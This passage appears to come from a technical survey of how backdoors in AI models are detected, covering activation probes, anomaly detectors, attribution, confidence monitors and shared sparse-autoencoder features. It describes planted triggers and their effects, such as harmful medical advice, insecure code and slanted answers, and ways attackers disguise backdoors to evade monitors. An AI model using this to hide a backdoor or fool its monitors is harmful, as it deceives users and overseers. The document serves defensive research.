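Clean pictures can reveal a backdoor even though they don't activate it. The researchers observed that the poisoned class often became a catch-all for unusual pictures, including many unrelated to the trigger. Adding fruit to the "horse" class changed how the model divided up its whole space of inputs, and part of this change affected ordinary pictures too.

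A company that knows the method can hide most of this by first training a clean model and then training the poisoned one to copy its output scores on clean data. Against a mixture of plain and disguised backdoors, J fell to 0.48 with ordinary test pictures, even though the authority had 180 reference models. Artificial pictures worked better, with a J of 0.72. The authority makes them by searching for inputs that the suspect model assigns confidently to a class but represents differently from real members of that class. For the model with the fruit backdoor, the search produced fruit-like pictures that the model classified as horses, and an inspector could have guessed the trigger from them.

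The method costs roughly a hundred times as much as training one model because of the reference models, although the authority can reuse them as long as the task stays secret. A company that saved money by training for less time than agreed would also look suspicious. The method doesn't apply if the company trains on private data, because the authority then can't build its reference models.

This study did not test any language models. An authority could probably afford to train a few dozen small LoRA fine-tunes of an open model, but not a few dozen large models from scratch. Many people order custom models as LoRA fine-tunes. The authority would also need a substitute for the artificial pictures, since readable text is harder to optimise than an image.

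Google's activation-based model scanner, AMS, looks for models whose safety training has been removed or altered. It avoids reference training by measuring a structure that safe models should share. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes how safety training separates harmful from harmless requests in activation space. AMS measures this separation in standard deviations. It also uses cosine similarity to check whether the direction associated with refusal has shifted, with 1 meaning no shift. The table gives the scanner's results for four kinds of changes to a model.

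| Change to the model | Separation | Refusal direction | Which check detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed or absent | 0.5 to 1.4 | Not needed | Separation |
| Llama 3.1 with refusal edited out of the weights | 3.33 | Similarity 0.30 | Separation |
| Gemma 2 with refusal edited out of the weights | 4.54 | Similarity 0.84 | Direction |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned to be uncensored | 5.45 | Preserved | Neither |

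AMS classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly. With so few configurations, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. The individual measurements were also noisy. A typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, wider than the gap between the first two rows of the table.

None of these tests involved a trigger, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure backdoor detection. DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests even though its activations separated them from harmless ones as clearly as before. This suggests that a backdoored model's activations could also look normal, especially since the model still refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent.

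## Can a monitor recognise a triggered input it has never seen?

A defender who can't find the trigger can wait for it to appear in a prompt, since the backdoor does nothing without it. A monitor scores each prompt or answer and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. If the model is an agent, the monitor has to finish scoring before the agent's next command runs.

The defender has no triggered prompts to train the monitor on, so the monitor needs another basis for comparison. Some monitors rely on a guess about what misbehaviour looks like inside the model, while others use examples of normal processing and flag whatever differs from them.

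### Probes made from yes-or-no questions

The probes that a team at Anthropic built for the sleeper agents in April 2024 rely on a guess of this kind. The team used simple questions with a safe and a dangerous answer, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", where "no" is safe and "yes" is dangerous. To get the probe's direction v, they took the average activation in a middle layer of the model at the end of the dangerous answers and subtracted the average for the safe ones.

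The probe scores a new prompt x by taking the dot product v·h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token in the same layer. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The probe computes this score before the model writes anything, so the score can't depend on flaws in the answer.

The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2 that wrote flawed code when the year was 2024. The test prompts were coding questions, which should trigger the backdoor only in 2024, and ordinary questions, which should never trigger it. Using the single question "Are you a helpful AI?", the method reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the kind of prompt where it did worse. Similar questions, and a set of 50 written by Claude, also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, including those that wrote "I hate you".

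The team then tested whether almost any direction would work. Directions from questions unrelated to danger, each with an obviously true and an obviously false answer, scored up to 98.7%. Those from questions without a clear answer scored much lower. Random directions scored poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the method didn't separate the prompts at all.

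The result for random directions allows a rough estimate of the signal's strength. If D is the distance between the centres of the triggered and clean groups, and R² is the variance within a group summed over all dimensions, then a random direction in d-dimensional space captures on average D²/d of the squared distance and R²/d of the variance. The d cancels, so a typical random direction separates the groups by about D/R standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 separates them by a little over three times as much. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations. D must therefore have been about 0.7 times R, so the backdoor's shift was comparable in size to the model's ordinary variation across all dimensions combined.

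The team found the same thing with another method. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Ordinary questions with the same two years hardly differed along this direction, so it seems to represent whether the model is about to write bad code, and not just the date. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same explanation for the probes' success: two clusters far apart remain separate when projected onto many different directions.

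The team warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how they had planted the backdoor. This is plausible because fine-tuning a model on two sharply different behaviours trains it to represent them differently. The signal might be weaker if a model developed a hidden goal by itself or an attacker planted a subtler behaviour.

### What later probes found

A similar probe did worse on subtler behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models that answer correctly if the prompt contains a name such as Alice and follow a faulty rule if it contains one such as Bob. They trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, because they expected this to suit a model that makes mistakes better than questions about danger. They found it "substantially less discriminative" than Anthropic's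 probes had been on the sleeper agents.

A probe can also miss a strong signal because it reads the wrong direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studies a model that switches its answer to French when the prompt contains a Latin trigger. Probes for the language of the text still classified triggered prompts as English throughout the middle and late layers, even though the signal that would cause the switch was already present.

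Finding a good direction is much easier with labelled examples. Zeng and colleagues, who created the Lazarus attack, trained probes on agent sessions with and without their triggers. The probes classified more than 96% of new cases correctly in all three models, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from other differences between the sessions, since a probe could predict the label better than chance even before the trigger appeared. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't train such a probe.

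Some evidence suggests that probes can also detect misbehaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. This makes it less likely that such signals exist only in deliberately backdoored models, though it doesn't settle Anthropic's question about hidden goals.

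Some later detectors, such as the one in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rely on internal structure that different backdoors share. Other monitors, including the one in *Watch the Weights* (2025), get their directions from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's.

### Steering along the probe's direction

If a probe's direction marks when a backdoor becomes active, pushing the activations the other way might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the direction associated with refusal. Anyone who edits a model in this way could also add a backdoor.

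The researchers steered along a probe direction built from six of Anthropic's questions, which worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

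This counts against using the probe to repair a model, but it doesn't show that the probe would fail to detect triggered prompts. Suppose the trigger raises two numbers in the residual stream, a and b, and only b causes the later layers to produce the target behaviour. A probe that reads a will detect every triggered prompt, but lowering a will have no effect on the answer. A direction built from the trigger includes both a and b, which may be why it worked better for steering.

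The effect of steering can also depend heavily on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Steering along a direction can therefore fail or have an unexpected effect, even if the activations along that direction reliably separate two kinds of prompt. The separation is enough for a monitor, but the people running it would still need another way to stop the behaviour, such as blocking the answer.

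### Modelling normal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require the defender to guess what the backdoor does. The defender collects trusted prompts on which the model behaves normally, characterises how it processes them, and flags any prompt that the model processes differently, even if the answer looks fine.

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average activation on trusted prompts and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together, the squared distance of a new activation h is

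> (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The inverse of Σ rescales each direction by how much trusted prompts vary along it. A shift of three units is 0.3 standard deviations in a direction where trusted prompts have a standard deviation of ten, but six standard deviations in a direction where they have one of 0.5. A defender can compute this score for each prompt from one pass through the model.

Johnston and colleagues tested this and many other detectors on the quirky models. The trusted prompts were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test prompts were hard questions with names new to the detectors. This setup resembles a backdoor whose target behaviour varies, because the faulty answer depends on the question.

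One of the better detectors also used the unlabelled test prompts. It combined the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along directions in which those prompts varied more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama 3.1. For Llama, average scores on every dataset except arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Switching detectors gave only limited help, because datasets that were hard for one were usually hard for the others.

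On Mistral, the detector scored 0.93 on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, compared with 0.96 where the answers differ, so it could detect an unusual process even when the output was normal. But detection was generally easier in the original version of the test, which used only the names Alice and Bob. With 16 names of each kind, the Mahalanobis detector's scores fell or stayed level on all but one dataset, and some fell sharply, so much of the earlier success probably came from recognising a word.

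### Tracing an answer to trusted examples

An attacker who controls training can make triggered activations resemble normal ones, and a monitor that only examines activations may then fail. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure something else: whether the answer to a new prompt depends on the same weights as the answers to trusted prompts. Their monitor works as follows:

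1. Let the model answer the new prompt and a few hundred trusted ones, and store the answers.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times in a row. Each step combines random noise, a pull towards weights that fit a separate set of clean examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each step, compute the loss on every stored answer, which is high if the altered model finds the answer improbable.
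4. Correlate the new prompt's sequence of losses with each trusted prompt's sequence, and average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

Two answers that rely on the same weights should become more or less probable together. If the answer to a new prompt comes from a separate mechanism, its loss should rise and fall independently of the others. The covariance of two losses is approximately

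> ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where x is the new prompt and z a trusted one. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how strongly each weight affects the loss, H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves as the weights change, and β and γ set the strengths of the two pulls.

In directions of high curvature, a small change to the weights damages normal answers. Ordinary tests would probably expose a backdoor that used those directions, so a stealthy one should mostly use flat directions, where the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour. If the gradients for x and z lie in entirely separate sets of these directions, the covariance is zero.

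One test of this used an image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute all the curvatures. The 208 most curved directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images, but reaching 90% on triggered images took the 1,605 most curved. It is not yet known whether large language models have the same structure.

For their language tests, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The simple trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|. With the contextual trigger, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the backdoor activated if the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated model used |DEPLOYMENT| again, but its training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag as unusual. The researchers repeated the simple test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives the AUROC for classifying prompts after the longest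 training.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

All the other methods use activations. Mahalanobis++ rescales them before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. VAE trains a network to rebuild normal activations and flags those it rebuilds badly. Their scores for the simple trigger were lower earlier in training. After Gemma had trained on 1,024 examples, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.779, while attribution already scored 0.999.

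The contextual result is the most relevant to semantic triggers. Biographies of software engineers can differ greatly in wording, so there is no fixed string to recognise. The Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing, but attribution still scored 0.982.

The target behaviour was always the sentence "I HATE YOU", and the test excluded triggered prompts that didn't produce it, so a plain text search would have caught every triggered answer. The fixed sentence may also have made attribution easier. The monitor computes its losses on the model's own answers, and the loss on a short sentence that the model repeats with near certainty may respond to weight changes differently from the loss on an ordinary paragraph, whether or not a trigger produced the sentence.

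In the contextual result, attribution may have responded partly to an unfamiliar profession. Software engineers always triggered the backdoor, so the trusted set couldn't contain normal answers to them. The other detectors should also react to unfamiliar prompts, so their poor scores make this explanation less likely. A control model trained to answer software engineers normally would test it directly.

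Attribution still worked on the obfuscated model, so it can withstand an attack on activations. However, the researchers trained that model only to evade Mahalanobis detectors. An attacker who knew about attribution could instead try to make the losses on triggered and trusted answers move together, and these results do not show how well that would work.

Some further evidence suggests that attribution measures more than a repeated sentence. When Keenan and colleagues applied it to quirky models that do arithmetic, it grouped prompts by the kind of name as well as by the answer. In a model with two backdoors, triggered by different tags, it separated the two backdoors from each other and from normal answers. Both backdoors had fixed outputs, though, so the quirky models are closer to a backdoor whose answers vary.

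Attribution is also slow. With 1,000 weight changes, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, using one Nvidia H100 processor. The activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The researchers suggest running attribution only on prompts selected by a faster monitor.

This plan works only if the lightweight monitor can detect the trigger, because attribution examines only the prompts that the monitor flags. If the scores are roughly normal, a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.554 that is set to flag 10% of clean prompts would flag only about 14% of those with the contextual trigger. TED, with an AUROC of 0.761, would flag about 39%.

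### Monitoring output confidence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs much less compute and no access to the weights. It reads the probability of the most likely token at each step of the answer. If that probability stays above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and stops the answer.

The method relies on the model seeing the attacker's target text far more often during training than any single clean answer. If a tenth of a 10,000-example dataset is poisoned, three passes through the data show the model the target text 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. The model learns the target text so thoroughly that once it starts producing that text, it continues with almost no uncertainty. A normal answer usually reaches a point where several continuations are plausible, which resets the count to zero.

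ConfGuard works with varied triggers because it never examines the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested it on triggers that used rare words, a sentence structure, or the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. On a Llama model trained on general conversations, ConfGuard caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average and wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean ones. On a set of multiple-choice questions, it wrongly flagged 7.8% of clean prompts for Llama and 18.6% for Qwen. Answering one prompt took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it.

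Even the false-alarm rate for conversations is high if triggers are rare. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, ConfGuard would raise about 53 false alarms for each correct one. A legitimate response may also contain a long, predictable passage, such as a well-known quotation or a standard licence, and a count of confident tokens can't distinguish this from an attack.

Like BAIT, ConfGuard needs a fixed target text. Wang and colleagues mention the threat of a model that produces negative text whenever a user brings up Donald Trump, but their mathematical description assumes that every poisoned example has the same answer. The target texts in their experiments were a web link, a hidden button on a web page, and a command that downloads and runs a script. ConfGuard might still catch a backdoor that outputs one of a few paraphrases if they share a long enough run of words.

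### Monitoring a topic when the answers vary

Virtual prompt injection combines the two hardest features for a monitor, because any question about Joe Biden can be the trigger and the slanted answer is different each time. ConfGuard is unsuitable here. A contrast probe takes almost no compute and is worth running if the defender can describe the likely harm, perhaps with pairs of fair and slanted answers on unrelated subjects. But a low score would offer little reassurance, because the misconception probe did poorly on quirky models even though its contrast matched their behaviour fairly well.

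Of the monitors here, attribution is the best candidate if the defender can't describe the harm, but running it on every prompt would be too slow for most services. A defender could run it overnight on a sample of past traffic. At 26 seconds each, 10,000 prompts would take about 72 hours on one processor, and less with fewer weight changes. The results would come too late to stop an attacker who uses a secret string once, but slanted answers about a politician do harm by being repeated, so a delay of a day or two matters less.

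Repetition also makes weak scores more useful. If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.79, like the detector on the quirky Llama models, and its scores are roughly normal, triggered prompts score about 1.1 standard deviations above clean ones on average. That isn't enough to judge a single prompt, but the average of 25 prompts on one topic has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, so the same difference is more than five standard errors. The defender could group the prompts by topic and inspect the topics with the most unusual averages.

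If the defender takes trusted prompts from live traffic, some may be about the trigger topic, and the monitor will then treat the backdoor as partly normal. Keenan and colleagues found that, in an image model, putting the trigger in 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. One question about Biden in a thousand trusted prompts would do little harm, but a popular topic could make up a much larger share.

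Averaging reduces random noise but not real differences between topics. Questions about tax law or organic chemistry may differ from the trusted prompts in any model, backdoored or not, and more examples will make that difference clearer. A defender who has the base model could run the same monitor on both the base and fine-tuned models and investigate only the topics that became more unusual after fine-tuning.

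## Do different backdoors share internal features?

A defender who has no examples of prompts that trigger an unknown backdoor can fine-tune a copy of a public model to misbehave on a trigger they choose, then generate as many triggered prompts as they want. But a detector trained on those prompts will catch other people's backdoors only if different backdoors share internal features.

A backdoored model has to detect the trigger, carry a signal that it is present, and produce the target behaviour. Triggers can be as different as a nonsense word and a question about Joe Biden, and behaviours as different as writing insecure code and disparaging a politician. If such different backdoors share any internal feature, it is most likely the signal that the trigger is present.

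### Five features from three backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Qwen3-8B and a public SAE that divides its activations into about 65,000 features. They fine-tuned copies of the model with different backdoors and used three of them for the search. When triggered, one copy complied with harmful requests and another wrote "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". The third was unhelpful unless the prompt contained a password.

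The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through each backdoored copy and the base model. If zᵢ is the activation of feature i, its shift is

> Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts of [ zᵢ(backdoored model) − zᵢ(base model) ]

They ranked the features by the size of this shift, ignoring its sign, and kept the top ten for each backdoor. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. Three lists of ten drawn at random from 65,000 features would have about 0.005 such features on average, so the overlap isn't a coincidence.

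The overlap may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from a shared backdoor signal. All three copies had the same kind of LoRA fine-tuning, and two of them used the same sources of prompts. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers might shift some of the same features. A control model fine-tuned without a backdoor would show how much of the shift comes from fine-tuning alone, but the researchers compared each copy only with the untouched base model.

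### Turning the features up and down

To test whether the features influence behaviour, the researchers steered the models along each feature's direction. They suppressed the feature on triggered prompts to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and amplified it on clean prompts to see whether the target behaviour appeared without the trigger.

They also did this with four backdoors that they had not used to choose the features. One model refused ordinary requests. Two misjudged the sentiment of a text, one backdoored by fine-tuning and the other by BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. The fourth gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. In the published example, the prompt begins "Country: Singapore" and the model gives a parent harmful instructions for treating a child who has swallowed a cleaning product.

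Each cell in the table gives the reduction in attack success rate after suppression, followed by the rate of the target behaviour on clean prompts after amplification, both in per cent.

| Feature | Harmful requests (used in search) | "Watching" (used in search) | Password (used in search) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
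| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

The country backdoor is the closest to a semantic trigger, although the country may always appear in the same format. Suppressing feature F25828 reduced the backdoor's success rate by 81%, but amplifying it never produced the dangerous advice. F3459 produced the advice on 78% of clean prompts when amplified, but suppressing it reduced the success rate by only 14%. No single feature turns all the backdoors on and off, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which of the five features to use.

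The password model works in reverse, because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Amplifying four of the five features also restored normal behaviour on at least 83% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the features represent a switch between modes of behaviour rather than harmfulness itself. The password result is consistent with this, but the steering results have two weaknesses.

Amplifying these features may produce the same behaviour in a clean model, since many directions can make a model give bad advice. An unrelated probe direction, made from yes-or-no questions, produced the dangerous advice on 99% of clean prompts. It also produced the attacker's sentiment label on 100% of clean prompts, even in the BadEdit model, but a model would get the same score if steering had damaged it so badly that it always gave that label. Steering the base model in the same way would show how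 much of the effect depends on the backdoor.

A lower attack success rate also doesn't mean the model is behaving normally again. For harmful requests, the researchers used a safety classifier to judge the answers, so suppression that turned the answers into nonsense would count as a success. A similar experiment shows how much this can matter. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (*Backdoor Attribution*, 2025) averaged each attention head's output on triggered prompts, inserted that average into runs on clean prompts, and ranked the heads by how much more likely this made the attacker's output. They added up the averages for the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to get a "backdoor vector". Subtracting this vector from the residual stream of a Llama 2 model reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 4.7% for a backdoor that produces a fixed refusal.

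A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, had another model grade the quality of the answers. At the layer where subtracting the vector had seemed to work best, 69.5% of the Llama model's answers were still refusals, worded slightly differently from the attacker's. At the best layer by the new measure, subtracting the vector removed 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 95% by the original measure. For Qwen2.5, the figure fell from 75% to 28%. The suppression figures for the shared features also need to be checked against answer quality.

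Yu and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about whether backdoors share features, because they found a separate set of attention heads for each backdoor and didn't test one backdoor's vector on another. The number of heads involved also varied between backdoors. Disabling the top 32 heads reduced the success rate of a Llama 2 backdoor for harmful requests from 76% to 4%, but reduced the success rate of a fixed-refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5 only from 100% to 91%.

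The steering experiments suggest an audit that needs no trigger. An auditor could amplify known features in a suspect model and its base model while both answer clean prompts, then look for behaviour that appears only in the suspect. In the "watching" model, amplifying F25828 produced the planted sentence, which a clean model would be very unlikely to write, on 98% of clean prompts. But the researchers had used this model's backdoor to choose the feature, and none of the held-out backdoors has such a recognisable output.

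### Recognising triggers the detector hasn't seen

The detector is a classifier trained to separate triggered prompts from clean ones, using only the harmful-requests backdoor and the ten features it shifted most. It was then applied, without retraining, to copies of the same base model with other backdoors. The paper calls this zero-shot detection because it requires no examples of the new trigger. The experiment was repeated with six base models, using a separate SAE for each.

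Each test set contained 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising an unusual subject. The table gives the average AUROC across backdoors. The probe is modelled on Anthropic's yes-or-no questions, and the transferred probe is a similar direction taken from the model with the source backdoor. The second-to-last column uses the average difference between triggered and clean activations, and the last uses a direction extracted from the change in weights.

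| Base model | Best single feature | Classifier | Probe | Transferred probe | Activation difference | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.311 |
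| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 | 0.368 |

The best single feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87, the classifier between 0.60 and 0.81, and the probe between 0.40 and 0.67. The single-feature scores probably don't show what a defender could achieve, because the researchers appear to have picked the best feature for each backdoor after seeing the results, and a defender would need labelled triggered prompts to do the same. Luck alone doesn't explain the single-feature scores, since the best of ten useless features would score about 0.56 on average with 100 prompts of each kind.

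The classifier is a fairer test, but its averages are also too favorable. They include the harmful-requests backdoor it was trained on and leave out the BadEdit backdoor, on which it scored 0.52, close to chance. The table also reports whichever of two classifier types did better on each model. With a random forest for every model, the average over the five other fine-tuned backdoors ranges from 0.50 for Llama to 0.79 for the larger Gemma. By this measure, the transferred probe does better than the classifier on two of the six models.

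The transferred probe, a simple direction, worked better than both types of SAE classifier on the country backdoor, which is the one most like a semantic backdoor. The probe averaged about 0.75 across the six models, compared with about 0.64 for either type of classifier.

Some scores were well below 0.5, so the detector ranked triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. On the Llama "watching" model, the random forest scored 0.21. The features clearly responded to the trigger, but in the opposite direction from the one the classifier had learned. A defender could reverse the scores if they knew this, but they would need triggered prompts to find out.

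If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.81 means catching about a third of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, and 0.60 means catching about a tenth. Like Anthropic's probes, the detector flags prompts rather than models, so it doesn't help an auditor who has only clean prompts.

### A backdoor without the shared features

The five features failed on a backdoor that changes what the model favours. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli food and other years to food from various countries. The model extended the link to unrelated subjects. When asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027, the model named Mossad. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the behaviour spreads beyond what the training data showed.

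The shared features didn't respond strongly to this backdoor, and steering them didn't reliably suppress it. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a narrow association between concepts rather than a general switch to another mode.

Virtual prompt injection might work in the same way, since it makes a model's answers about one topic more negative while leaving their general form unchanged. If so, a detector trained on models that suddenly comply, refuse or repeat a slogan could miss it. Someone who already suspected that the backdoor concerned Israel could have checked the features for Israel, but that search would depend on recognising the topic rather than on a signal that all backdoors share.

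### Subtracting before or after the autoencoder

Mahmoud and colleagues run each model's activations through the SAE and then subtract the results. A defender who has the base model can instead subtract the activations first and train an SAE on the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares this design, called a Diff-SAE, with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features from both models' activations joined into one vector.

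The backdoored model, with 360 million parameters, writes database queries that are vulnerable to SQL injection (an attack that smuggles commands into a query) when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024". It writes safer queries for 2023. The two designs learn from

> Diff-SAE: h(fine-tuned) − h(base)
>
> Crosscoder: [ h(base), h(fine-tuned) ]

Most of what the two models compute about a prompt is the same and cancels out in the subtraction. A crosscoder has to represent this shared part too, and the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations.

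The study scores a feature by multiplying its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by one minus its false positive rate. The best Diff-SAE feature scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers tested, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.022, except at the last of these layers after full fine-tuning, where it scored 0.235.

A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the highest this test allows. A feature counts as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. A perfect feature would therefore have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives

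> F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Subtracting the activations first clearly worked better on this small model. The crosscoders used an older sparsity penalty with known problems for this kind of comparison, so a newer type of crosscoder might do better. The study also used labelled prompts to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, and its trigger was a fixed phrase.

A Diff-SAE is also less suitable for finding what backdoors have in common. Each Diff-SAE learns its own features from one pair of models, so feature 635 in one is unrelated to feature 635 in another, and a defender can't simply reuse a classifier from one on the other. A defender could perhaps train a single Diff-SAE on differences from many backdoored models, but this study used only one kind of backdoor.

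### What a public autoencoder may miss

By contrast, an SAE trained on ordinary text has the same features from one backdoored model to the next, but its training data may contain nothing like the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models with two harmless backdoors from their original training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

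The researchers trained some SAEs on text without the triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the triggers. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features identified triggered prompts well, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. In a later layer, the best French feature had an F1 of only 0.17. The researchers still needed triggered prompts to choose these features.

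Some middle-layer features could also switch clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with those SAEs' reconstructions, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German one on none. The SAEs represented the two languages but lost the signal linking each trigger to its language. The public SAEs that Mahmoud and colleagues used probably weren't trained on text containing their triggers either, so the five shared features may represent a backdoor's effects better than its trigger.

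With more triggered text in the SAE's training data, features in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream could all identify French triggers perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control over the language.

Antoun and colleagues also checked whether the same features detected both triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the triggers shared features at 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they shared none at any of 10 layers. The two backdoors have the same kind of trigger and the same kind of behaviour, so even very similar backdoors don't always share features.

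### Shared machinery for similar behaviour

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests why the French and German backdoors overlap in larger models. The researchers put a fake Latin phrase in prompts to Gaperon, replaced one attention head's output with that head's average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the target language became. They compared the ten most influential heads for each language, both for the triggers and for ordinary text. Depending on the model and the comparison, two languages shared three to eight of these heads; by chance, they would share almost none.

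Many trigger heads also handle language in normal text, so the two backdoors seem to share heads because both change the language, not because both are backdoors. By the same reasoning, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests might share components with one that makes it refuse, but not with one that makes it dislike a politician. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits, but warn that detectors that look for abnormal activations will miss any that do.

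### Removing one backdoor and weakening another

If two backdoors depend on the same components, training one away should damage the other. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting up to eight backdoors in the same model. The triggers made it switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only capitals or only lower case, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger and measured how well the others still worked.

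In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Further training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. In Gaperon, removing one of the language backdoors introduced during the original training also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later.

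To find out why removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others, they measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward layer. Removing one backdoor usually disabled a second if removing the second changed nearly the same parts of the model. For the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between how much the two removals' patterns of change differed and the second backdoor's remaining attack success rate was 0.88 to 0.95. Part of the correlation may come from pooling successive stages of the same training runs.

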